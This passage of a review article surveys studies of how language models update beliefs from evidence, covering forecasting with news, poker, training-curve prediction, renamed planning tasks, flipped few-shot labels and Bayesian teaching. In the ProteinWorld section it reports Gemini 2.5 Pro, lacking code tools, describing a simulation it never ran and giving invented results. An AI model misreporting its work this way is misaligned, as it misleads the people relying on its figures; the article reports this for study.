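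| Ibis0 with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | +1.01 | 4.16 |

Most of the order effects are small, but moving one result to the front shifted the classifier by more than a quarter of its total gain from 16 results. The errors on contradictory pairs are more serious. An error of 7.54 decibans is as large as the effect of two red chips. Exact addition isn't required, since two opposite reports of the same experiment aren't independent and a careful reader might doubt both. But GPT-5.6-Sol came very close to it, so the task is manageable.

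The three Ibis0 models all started as Qwen3. Two of them learned by stating a probability and receiving a reward based on the Brier score. The third, the classifier, outputs a single number instead of text. All three beat the constant forecast in every area. Training without reasoning cut the Brier score from 0.334 to 0.193 and raised the slope from 0.13 to 0.89.

The classifier makes the best forecasts in the table, but its updates are too large and it has the worst order effect. A tester who looked only at forecast quality would choose the wrong model for a task in which evidence keeps arriving.

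The training also taught the models less about evidence in general than these gains suggest. When Igoe and colleagues trained classifiers on two areas and tested them on the third, the classifiers kept 58 to 86% of the improvement in calibration but practically none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. Half the hypotheses in every area are true, so a model could carry over the habit of answering near 50% without having learned to weigh an unfamiliar result. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this even split may explain why the calibration improvement transferred.

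They also used the classifier to choose which hidden result to reveal next, by calculating how much each candidate was expected to reduce the classifier's uncertainty. The first result chosen this way reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 for models that simply named a candidate. However, the classifier also measured the reduction for every method, which favours the method that relies on it. Judged by belief in the correct answer, that method did only slightly better than Opus 5.

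### Reading an opponent at poker

In two-player poker, the evidence is the cards on the table and the opponent's actions. A program can calculate a reference posterior by listing every hand the opponent might hold. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain (2026) calculated one posterior from the cards alone and another from both the cards and the opponent's actions. They compared both posteriors with 1,084 beliefs elicited from Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model.

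The model's beliefs were closer to the card odds than to the odds that include the opponent's actions. The difference was reliable but only 0.014 on a distance scale that runs from 0 to about 1. The model also gave the weakest class of hands a 17% probability, while the reference gave it 66%. This error seems to come from a bad prior, and a model that misjudges the cards this badly can hardly be anchored to the card odds.

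Llama's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. Ilanyan and Jain suggest that this is belief inertia, but inert beliefs would hardly move, and Llama's moved a good deal, by nearly the same amount whether the evidence was strong or weak. As with Qwen3 on the biological hypotheses, the model's beliefs changed but ended up near the wrong answer.

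In the repeated games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, made internal belief updates that started at about the right size but shrank as the game went on, becoming too small in late rounds. In early rounds, these updates also followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the model's stated beliefs did. Any description of the model as overreacting or underreacting therefore needs to name the game, the round and the method of elicitation.

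### Predicting the rest of a training run

Training a language model can take weeks, and researchers watch the early results to decide whether a run is worth finishing. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can make the same judgment on 682 real runs. A model received the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the run's settings, description and code, and predicted the curve at eight later points.

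The skill score compares a forecast's error with the error of repeating the last observed value. A forecast no better than repetition scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. On loss curves, which track a model's prediction error during training and are usually smooth, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, so its error was about a third of that from repetition. LC-PFN, a curve-fitting program given no information about the experiment beyond the early curve, scored 0.62, so the shape of that early curve is evidently enough for most of the improvement over repetition.

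Reward curves from reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, are much noisier. The best language model scored 0.43 on these, compared with 0.13 for the best curve fitter in the main comparison. About a third of the strongest model's advantage came from reading the description and code. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether models could predict which of two training runs would do better. In these runs, a change to the code took effect only after the first 20% of training, so the early curves contained no evidence about it. The simplest prediction, that the run then ahead would stay ahead, was right for 46% of the 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 got all 36 right from a description of the change.

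These forecasts are excellent, but they don't show evidence integration of the kind an observation sweep measures. The models had to rely on what they learned in training about the effects of such a change, because the observed curves didn't contain that information. If the test had reported only how often the models picked the winner, we might have concluded that they were using the curves.

Adding the results of related runs to the prompt did help, reducing the error on loss curves by 39%. This is better evidence that the models use the information in the prompt, although it doesn't show whether they gave the related runs the right weight.

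### Revising forecasts as news arrives

News is harder to use in a sweep because nobody knows how much an article should change a forecast. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) used human forecasters as the standard, comparing models' probabilities before and after an article with the average forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, at the same two times. The models' forecasts often moved in the right direction but, according to the study, not far enough.

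This conclusion needs some caution. Jhang notes that the main text, which covers 1,613 pairs of questions and articles, doesn't directly compare how far the models and the humans moved their forecasts. The human forecasters could also react to everything else that happened between the two dates, so if they read ten articles and the model read one, their forecasts should move further.

A tester can have the evidence written instead, but the writer may give away the answer. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, had a language model write background, facts and analysis for 40 questions from a prediction market. Seven other models then forecast the outcomes at four levels of evidence, starting with none. When the writer knew the outcome but had been told not to reveal it, the average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.52 to 0.69. When the writer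 didn't know the outcome, it rose only to 0.57.

So almost three quarters of the apparent updating disappeared, even though an earlier check had found explicit leaks in under 2% of the material. The writer who knew the outcome may have chosen and strengthened the facts that pointed to it, or the writer who didn't know it may have missed the decisive facts. Igoe and colleagues avoid the problem by using measurements that laboratories had already recorded.

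Jenkins and Cardei also show that raw gains in probability are unfair to models with good priors, because a forecast that starts high has less room to rise. Gains in decibans have no such ceiling. With four levels, the fitted slope of a forecast that never falls is at most 0.4 × (1 − its starting value) per level. A model that starts at 0.50 can reach a slope of 0.20, while one that starts at 0.90 can't exceed 0.04 however well it uses the evidence.

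A more realistic test lets the model search for news itself. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the first three months of 2026 to AI agents, which could search each day's articles and revise their forecasts on 330 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 24.8% accurate, compared with 17.9% without the new articles, so it clearly used them. But its accuracy was 31.2% when it answered each question from scratch one day before the outcome.

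Goel and colleagues take the gap between 24.8% and 31.2% as a sign that the agent adapts inefficiently. The agent may have anchored on its earlier forecasts, but it also had to choose which questions to revisit in the replay, whereas in the fresh test it could focus fully on each one. Repeating the fresh test with the agent's old forecast in the prompt would separate these explanations. If accuracy stayed at 31%, anchoring would not explain the gap.

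They also started several agents from the poor forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. After three months of news, none had caught up with a forecaster who makes no predictions, even though the agents could see that their scores were negative. Some of these agents had done much better from their own starting points. This is the strongest evidence of anchoring in any of the news studies, but neglect could still explain part of it, since a forecast also stays the same if the agent never revisits it. In early runs, two of the models submitted forecasts on the first day and then skipped ahead without looking at the news, until the researchers added prompts to encourage updates.

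Sometimes a forecast changes because of evidence about what the question counts. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), an agent had to predict whether a price would reach $188 in a certain week. It found a daily high of $189.33 and raised its probability to 0.98. Then it learned that only prices after the market was created counted, and it lowered its probability to 0.58 and eventually to 0.45. The agent was right to reverse most of its first update.

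The agents in *FutureSim* could keep notes between days. Goel and colleagues tested three of them without notes, and they did worse. When a search turned up only weak or outdated articles, an agent with notes often kept its earlier, well-judged forecast, while one without them reasoned from scratch and was drawn to an unsupported alternative. But agents also came to treat their own old notes as established fact, which led to overconfident mistakes.

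## Removing familiar names and meanings

Real evidence usually comes from subjects that language models have read about, so a correct prediction can have several explanations. Suppose a model sees an agent make a few moves in stacking blocks and correctly predicts which tower the agent is building. The model may remember the problem from its training text, it may have a sensible prior about which towers are likely, or it may have inferred the goal from the moves. More training improves all three, so a newer model's higher score doesn't show which improved.

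Recall can be hard to rule out. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (2025), models solved programming and maths problems even when the text was garbled beyond human recognition and missing key instructions. They could not do this with problems published after their training data ended, so they had almost certainly memorised the older ones.

### What each control takes away

A tester can remove some of what a model might already know and see how well it still predicts. The usual controls remove different things:

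| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming objects and actions | The everyday meaning of the words | The structure of the problem, which a model may still recognise |
| Invented or private facts | Anything the model could have read about the case | General knowledge of similar cases |
| Arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar" | The meaning of the answers | The meaning of the examples |
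| Flipped labels | The agreement between the examples and the labels' usual meaning | That meaning, which now favours the wrong answer |
| Shuffled labels | The link between each example and its label | The format, the possible answers and how often each occurs |
| Deleting the evidence but keeping the question | All the observations | The prior, and anything the question gives away |

Private facts provide some of the clearest evidence that models can learn from a prompt, because their training text could not have contained the answers. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) used private messages between two of the researchers. Models were given some messages labeled with the writer's name and had to identify who wrote another. All but one did better than guessing.

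*PhysGym*, by Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), tests whether an AI agent can discover the equation behind each of 97 physics problems by running a limited number of experiments. At the first level, the agent gets a full description of the problem. The next levels remove the description of the setting, then the meanings of the variables, and finally their names, so that *m* for mass becomes "var_1". The agent must then rely mostly on its experiments, although guessing familiar kinds of equation would still help because the equations come from real physics.

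### Blocks World under other names

The best-known renamed task is Mystery Blocksworld, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2023. "Pick up" becomes "attack", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. The rules stay the same, so the original plans still work once the names are translated. According to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026), the same group reported in 2024 that ordinary models' accuracy fell to almost zero on this version, while the early reasoning models scored 20 to 30%.

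Newer models lose much less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight planning domains, some with hundreds of blocks. They then replaced every name with a random string. The study has since added newer models, and its results now look like this:

| Solver | Solved with normal names | Solved with random strings | Loss |
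|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gusmão and colleagues think such losses confirm that models use world knowledge instead of searching for a plan. That may be true of GPT-4.1, but it doesn't fit well with the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost only 14 problems.

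Recognising the disguised domains doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so well. In its reasoning, the model often identified four of the eight domains from their structure, for example recognising the puzzle game Sokoban from a grid with things to push. It never identified the other four. When the problems were disguised, it solved seven fewer in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it often recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

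Results for a single domain are less reliable than these totals. In one domain, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41 of 45 problems when the names were random strings, but only 31 when they were normal. Renaming is unlikely to have made the problems easier, so a difference of several problems in one domain may mean little.

### The missing test of goal recognition

Gusmão and colleagues left open whether GPT-OSS-20B would still improve with more observations if the domains had unfamiliar names. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested this. The planning results can't answer the question, because a model that finds plans well may still be poor at inferring someone else's goal from part of a plan.

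The test would be more informative if it renamed blocks and actions separately. Renaming only the blocks would stop the towers from spelling words, which would remove any preference for common words, but the model could still use what it learned about stacking in training. If the test renamed only the actions and facts, the towers would still spell words, but the model would have to infer from the listed rules what each observed action implies about the goal.

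If GPT-OSS-20B's precision still rose steeply with renamed actions, that would be strong evidence that it infers goals from the rules and the observations. The test could also help explain GPT-4o's accuracy with little evidence, which Gusmão and colleagues attribute to world knowledge. If that accuracy persisted under both kinds of renaming, world knowledge would be very unlikely to explain it. A more likely explanation would be that GPT-4o often returns several goals at once.

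### Is renamed text just harder to read?

The main objection to renaming is that it makes a problem harder to read as well as less familiar. A person following instructions about blocks that "crave" each other would also make more mistakes, but those mistakes wouldn't show that the person can't make inferences.

The choice of replacement words matters a great deal. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the same 300 four-block puzzles under 15 sets of names. It solved 96% with the normal names but between 5% and 47% with the others, although the puzzles required the same plans each time. Scores were lowest when the names had a coherent meaning of their own, such as "plant" and "harvest" or the steps of a legal case, and higher when the names didn't fit together. A test using only one set of replacement names could have shown almost total failure or a fairly respectable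 score.

When random strings replaced the familiar names, QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as Blocks World, translated the strings back and reasoned for only about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for other renamed versions. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that some version of the renamed puzzle was in the model's training data.

They also made the renamed words easier for the model without changing the puzzle. They took the model's internal representations of the renamed actions from late in successful attempts and inserted them early in new ones, which raised accuracy from 33% to as much as 43%. Some of the original drop in accuracy therefore came from having to learn what the words meant. Learning from a list of rules that "attack" means "pick up" is also a kind of inference, but not the kind an observation sweep is meant to measure.

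Extra reasoning can sometimes make up for unfamiliar words. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (2026) renamed everything in a game about proving basic facts about numbers. Every model took longer. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became less accurate, whereas GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models kept their accuracy. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a planning system built on Qwen3-32B needed a higher reasoning limit to get past 70% on the version of Blocks World with misleading words. A drop in accuracy is therefore hard to interpret if the model reached its reasoning limit, as Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes did on the renamed planning problems.

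To help separate the two explanations, the tester can keep the renamed text but add a glossary that gives the original word for each new one. If accuracy recovers, the model had been missing the meanings. If it stays low, the unfamiliar text itself is probably the problem. The tester can also ask simple questions in the renamed terms, such as what is true after a single action. If the model can't answer these, the test can't yet measure how it uses evidence.

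### Flipped labels and the pull of the prior

In few-shot learning, a prompt contains some labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and the model labels a new one. Each example is evidence of how the labels are used. If the tester flips the labels, so that every good review counts as negative, this evidence contradicts what the model learned in training.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, showed models 16 examples of each label. When all the labels were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the true labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the examples. Small models changed much less, and the GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", larger models also gained more from added examples. In these tests, larger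 models used evidence better, even though they presumably also had stronger priors.

Extra training to follow instructions made Google's PaLM models better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar" from examples, but worse at overriding their priors to follow flipped labels. When the labels in the examples were flipped, the ordinary PaLM models' accuracy, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-trained models' accuracy never fell clearly below 50%.

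Kossen and colleagues disputed the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. They measured the models' probabilities at every possible number of examples and found that small models also learned the flipped labels to some extent. But the models remained less certain than with normal labels, and their uncertainty eventually stopped falling. Arbitrary labels were easier to learn than flipped ones and harder than normal ones. Kossen and colleagues concluded that examples can't fully overcome a preference learned in training.

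This is good evidence of prior anchoring in those older models, although a limited memory for examples could produce the same pattern. Suppose training gives the normal meaning of the labels a permanent advantage of 4 in log-odds, and the examples can add at most 6 because older ones lose their influence. The log-odds for the label the examples support would then level off at 10 with normal labels, 6 with arbitrary ones and 2 with flipped ones. With flipped labels, the model's confidence would never exceed 0.88, however many examples it saw. Kossen and colleagues found that the models were influenced more by recent examples, which is consistent with this explanation.

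Kossen and colleagues also explained why Min and colleagues had earlier found that random labels barely hurt accuracy. The earlier study used a fixed set of 16 examples and considered only which answers the models chose. When Kossen and colleagues measured the probabilities, random labels almost always made predictions worse in tasks the models could do, and the effect grew with more examples. Becoming less certain is the right response to labels that follow no pattern.

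More recently, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight small open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and concluded that examples can't override the meaning of labels. The results don't support a conclusion that strong. The main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so any model would score zero.

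In his other results, the examples changed accuracy a good deal. On one set of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 90.4% of the time without examples and 47.4% after eight examples with flipped labels. Accuracy on such reviews had dropped by only 5 to 10 points after one example, so it might have kept falling with more than eight. But 47.4% is about what guessing would give, so the examples may have taught the model the flipped rule in about half the cases, or they may just have confused it. The prompt still told it to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, which contradicted the examples.

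Models can also copy labels from the prompt, which makes such results even harder to interpret. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) showed six small base models eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", then described a dog. Qwen3-8B was right 86% of the time with balanced labels and never with identical ones. When the labels were a mixture of nonsense words, four models assigned 42 to 67% of the probability to the nonsense words and less than 0.2% to "dog".

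Liu argues that a Bayesian would treat varied nonsense labels as uninformative. That seems too strict, because after seeing eight of them a Bayesian could reasonably expect another. Still, a model can learn which labels are allowed without learning when each applies. A label test should therefore score only the choice between the allowed labels, and its examples should include each label equally often.

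### Uncertainty under remapped words

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) used several of these controls in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*. They gave open models 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 statements such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word to judge. They measured each model's uncertainty about its answer and where its internal activations fell along the direction in which they varied most.

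In four of the five models, uncertainty fell and the internal position shifted as the examples accumulated. In the fifth, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the internal position had almost no correlation with the number of examples (−0.01, compared with 0.92 for Qwen2.5-7B). Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the compressed form in which the model stores the preceding text, but it was the only model tested that stores text this way.

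They then tried three controls. When they replaced familiar words with unrelated ones, uncertainty still fell and the internal position still moved. When they shuffled the labels or removed the evidence, they saw little or no movement. They concluded that the models respond to the information in the examples rather than the format of the prompt.

How much the remapping shows depends on which words were replaced, and the paper's descriptions disagree. A figure caption mentions replacing the labels, while the main text mentions replacing the sentiment words. If the labels were replaced, so that "happy is positive" became "happy is blick", a model could still learn that "blick" goes with cheerful words. Shuffling the labels would destroy that pattern, which would explain the contrast between the two controls. If the sentiment words were replaced, giving "blick is positive", a model could learn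 nothing about a new word from the examples except how often "positive" occurs. Shuffling doesn't change that, so both controls should have had the same effect.

The reference posterior has a related problem because shuffling the labels does not change it. Agarwal and colleagues state that shuffling reduces it to the prior, but they calculate it from the numbers of positive and negative labels. Six positive and two negative labels give the same posterior in any arrangement, and with only one example there is nothing to shuffle. The control that removes the evidence is also weak if it leaves only the question, because the prompts are then identical at every level and we should not expect uncertainty to fall.

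The experiment's design is promising, but its result is ambiguous. Falling uncertainty also doesn't show that a model is learning the right thing, since it could be growing more confident in a wrong answer. When the researchers removed the internal direction from Pythia-410M, the model's answers didn't get correspondingly worse, so the direction seems to reflect the model's uncertainty without being solely responsible for its predictions.

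### Familiarity as a level, inference as a slope

Renaming is most useful in combination with an observation sweep. The simplest version has four conditions, with familiar or renamed material and little or much evidence. Suppose a model has to choose among five goals and gets these results:

| Material | Little evidence | Much evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
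| Renamed | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

Familiarity adds 20 points at both levels of evidence, and the extra evidence adds 20 points whether or not the names are familiar. A model that relied only on what it knew about the familiar goals would score 60% in both columns of the top row and 20%, the rate for guessing, in both columns of the bottom row. Gusmão and colleagues had this clean separation in mind when they took the starting level to measure familiarity and the slope to measure evidence integration.

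Real results are rarely so tidy, because accuracy and probability can't rise above 100%. Suppose the added evidence is worth 2.0 in log-odds, and familiarity changes only the prior. The first two rows below show a model that uses the evidence equally well with both kinds of material. In the last row, it gets only half as much out of the renamed evidence:

| Material | Probability of the right answer, before | After | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
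|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.90 | 0.985 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Renamed, evidence used fully | 0.50 | 0.88 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Renamed, evidence half used | 0.50 | 0.73 | 23 | 1.0 |

The model seems to learn more from renamed evidence when gains are measured in percentage points, even when it uses only half of that evidence. Measuring the gains in log-odds gives the correct comparison. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that commercial models gained less from examples than open ones did, and presented this as confirming a Bayesian prediction that models with stronger priors should benefit less. A ceiling on accuracy could produce the same result, even if both kinds of model learned equally well.

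Familiarity can also change the slope. As in Blocks World, knowing how the actions work makes each observation more useful, so a shallower slope after renaming doesn't mean the model was only recalling answers before. Reading difficulty can flatten the slope too, because each added observation also contains unfamiliar names, so the glossary is needed at both levels of evidence.

### When the prior favours the wrong answer

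A sweep is more informative if the model starts out believing something false. Suppose the evidence adds 4.0 in log-odds to the right answer, which has a prior of either 0.90 or 0.10. Three of the reasoners from the two-bag task would end up here:

| Reasoner | Starting at 0.90 | Starting at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.998 | 0.86 |
| Halves each update | 0.985 | 0.45 |
| Ignores the evidence | 0.90 | 0.10 |

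All three reasoners name the right answer with the good prior, so accuracy can't distinguish them, but only the one that follows Bayes' rule does so with the bad prior. Because recall and a sensible prior both count against the right answer in that case, a model that reaches it has probably used the observations.

A wrong answer in such a case still doesn't prove anchoring, since weak evidence shouldn't overturn a strong prior. To show anchoring, the tester has to know that the evidence is strong enough to reverse the prior, or at least show that other solvers with the same prior change their answers when given the same evidence.

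If a tester keeps only the cases that a model got wrong without evidence, the model will have missed some of them by chance and would get those right on a second try, even without evidence. The tester can measure this effect by repeating the prompt without evidence. A better approach is to build the conflict between prior and evidence into the material, as flipped labels do.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) does this with images. Models saw between 0 and 32 examples, and the harder version of each task mixed real images with altered ones that contradicted what the models had learned in training. Where possible, the examples had equal numbers of each label, so a model couldn't improve just by learning which answer was more common. The study found that examples can help models overcome their priors, which varying the number of examples with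 only familiar images could not have shown.

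## What reasoning, tools and training change

Renaming and relabelling change the task. Other experiments keep the task the same but let the model reason before answering, run code or train on examples of good updating. A model may ignore most of the evidence when it has to answer at once but use all of it when it can write out its working, so calling it anchored to its prior could be a mistake.

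### Twenty questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues used two tasks for their comparison. In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. It keeps a list of candidates and, after each answer, gives the probability that each candidate fits all the answers so far. These numbers, rescaled to sum to one, are its posterior.

To compute the reference posterior, the researchers ask the model separately how probable each answer would be for each animal, then multiply these likelihoods. An animal that fits each of ten answers with a probability of 0.9 should end up with 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the weight of an animal that fits all ten with certainty. As in other coherence tests, a model can be wrong about animals and still get a perfect score.

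The other task, ProteinWorld, has an external standard. Each of its five invented worlds contains eight classes of protein, with made-up names such as Xylocorein, and six experiments for telling them apart. In the simple version, an experiment gives the exact value of one attribute, and the prompt lists the average and variance of every attribute for every class. The posterior can then be calculated with a standard formula. Each class is the right answer once in each world, which makes 40 runs. The 20 Questions test also has 40 runs, one per animal.

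The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

Here *p* is the reference posterior and *q* is the one the model reports. For each possible answer, the formula takes the logarithm of the reference probability divided by the model's probability. It then averages these logarithms, weighted by the reference probabilities. The result is zero only if the two posteriors are identical. After two red chips in the two-bag task, it is 0.057 for the reasoner that halves its updates and 0.26 for the one that ignores the chips.

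The information loss that Chen and colleagues used has the same form, but with *p* and *q* swapped. Filbry and colleagues chose this version because it heavily penalises a model for ruling out an answer that is still possible. That mistake matters in a sequence because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence comes later.

They also ran an ideal agent that updates by Bayes' rule and chooses its own questions or experiments. Their second measure is the probability this agent gives to the true answer, minus the model's probability for it. The gap includes the effect of poor choices, because each new choice depends on current beliefs. In ProteinWorld, though, an agent that never repeats an experiment has done all six by the end, so the final gap should come mostly from how the model updates.

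### From rough guesses to exact posteriors

Without reasoning, all five open models that Filbry and colleagues tested deviated substantially from Bayes' rule on both tasks after only a few observations, and they ended at least 30 percentage points behind the ideal agent. The weaker models almost never identified the animal and did little better than chance in ProteinWorld.

Stronger models eliminated the candidates that the evidence ruled out but updated too little between the remaining ones, as an example with four proteins shows. The prior was even, and one experiment gave a value of −1.47. That result practically rules out two of the proteins and is about 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, so the reference posterior is 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, correctly gave the other two proteins zero probability but put Xylocorein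 at 0.643 and Nebulase at 0.357. In log-odds, it moved about a sixth as far towards Xylocorein as it should have.

With its reasoning mode on, the same model gave exactly the right answer. It listed the averages and variances, calculated the likelihood for each protein, multiplied by the prior and rescaled. All three models that could reason came close to zero divergence on the simple version of ProteinWorld, however many results they had. Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off by the length limit. Without a limit, the models kept checking a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

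Reasoning also helped a good deal in 20 Questions, where Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent over as many as ten answers. This result is harder to interpret because the test used token probabilities when a model answered without reasoning, but stated numbers when it reasoned. A model that only decides whether an animal fits can give "Yes" almost the same token probability for a good fit as for a perfect one. Reasoning can also change the likelihoods behind the reference posterior. In ProteinWorld, all the models stated their probabilities and the reference was fixed, so its results are better evidence that reasoning itself made the difference.

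### When the model needs a computer

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, attributes depend on one another and most experiments add noise. No formula gives the posterior, so Filbry and colleagues estimated it by simulation, drawing 30,000 random proteins from each class and averaging how well they matched the results. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning alone, then let it run Python code.

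In an example with four proteins and two results, it gave these probabilities. The last row is this reference's own calculation from the rounded figures:

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
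| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| Divergence | 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | below 0.01 |

With reasoning only, Gemini set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation. It couldn't run one, but it described doing so and reported invented results. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it used the average value of an attribute to rule out two proteins that together still had a probability of 0.42. This answer has the largest divergence because it assigned zero probability to both proteins.

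When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million draws per protein. Across all runs, its divergence fell close to zero and it matched the ideal agent. So its failure without code did not come from misunderstanding the evidence, though a tester who saw only the probabilities could easily have concluded that it did.

The same progress may make some outside help unnecessary. BED-LLM, a framework Choudhury and colleagues presented in 2026, plays 20 Questions using a model only to estimate simple likelihoods and ordinary software to do the rest of the calculation. Filbry and colleagues compared it with a single prompt that told a reasoning model to do everything itself. With the three models they tried, the prompt worked about as well as BED-LLM, and better at some stages.

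### Bets that are sure to lose

Before comparing posteriors, Filbry and colleagues checked whether the models' numbers followed the rules of probability. They used a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. In one case, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and in a separate conversation an 88% chance that it would not. A bettor using those probabilities would accept $1.23 as a fair price for two tickets, one on each outcome, even though exactly one of them will pay $1.

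The test had 30 scenarios. In ten, the model estimated the probabilities of an event and its opposite, which must sum to one. Another ten used a series of thresholds. For instance, Nvidia's share price can't be more likely to fall below $140 than below $150, yet Gemini gave a 90% chance for $140 and 80% for $150. The last ten described one event in two ways.

Almost every combination of model and rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half the scenarios when each question came in a new conversation. The rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B when the questions all came in one conversation.

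The high rate across conversations may overstate the problem. The models gave one randomly sampled answer per question, and any discrepancy counted, so a model whose answers vary by a few points would fail often. The rate within a conversation is low because a model that can see its earlier 35% only has to subtract it from 100%. The results support treating numbers from one conversation as a coherent set. But in observation sweeps that use a separate prompt at each level, part of any change between levels may be this kind of inconsistency.

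### Training on an ideal assistant's guesses

Training changes the model, so it can improve updating even when the model must answer immediately. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with an assistant that recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the model picks one of three flights for a simulated user, then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a user can have a strong or weak preference in either direction, or no preference, which gives 624 possible users. After every round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

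The ideal assistant starts with all 624 users equally likely and rules out those who would have chosen differently. It is right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The researchers trained three small models to imitate its recommendations, including its early mistakes. They trained other copies on the flights the users actually wanted. Accuracy after the first and fifth rounds, in per cent, was as follows, where guessing would give 33:

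| Model | Untrained | Trained on users' choices | Trained on the ideal assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

Training a model to imitate the ideal assistant's guesses, which are often wrong, worked better than training it on the right answers. A likely reason is that one or two choices aren't enough to determine what a user wants, so the right answer often depends on information the model doesn't have, while the ideal assistant's guess depends only on what the model has also seen. Errors alone don't help, since Gemma reached only 45% when trained on the users' choices with 40% of them replaced by random wrong ones.

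The untrained models' flat curves look like prior anchoring, but Gemma also couldn't turn known preferences into a choice of flight. Thirty rounds instead of five didn't help it, and neither did a prompt to think step by step. It scored only 38% even when the prompt described the ideal assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, so its accuracy would have stayed low even if it had updated perfectly. When Qiu and colleagues asked Gemma what the user preferred and calculated the best flight from its answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%, so it had learned more about the user's preferences than its recommendations showed.

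Results with real people come closer to anchoring. When 500 human participants played the user, the untrained models did well from the start and didn't improve. Most people want cheap flights, so a model can often be right without learning about the person it is helping. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes this shortcut as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option. Gemma scored about 60% on simulated users whose preferences matched those of real participants, and did worse the further a user's preferences were from its prior. Unlike the goal-recognition sweep, this test includes users for whom the prior is wrong.

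The tests with human participants also exposed a weakness in the ideal assistant, which assumes that users always choose consistently and so permanently rules out any set of preferences that conflicts with a single choice. People sometimes choose inconsistently, and some of the trained models were more accurate with human users than the assistant they had learned from. Gemma was also more accurate than the assistant when simulated users chose at random 10 to 60% of the time.

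### How much of the skill carried over

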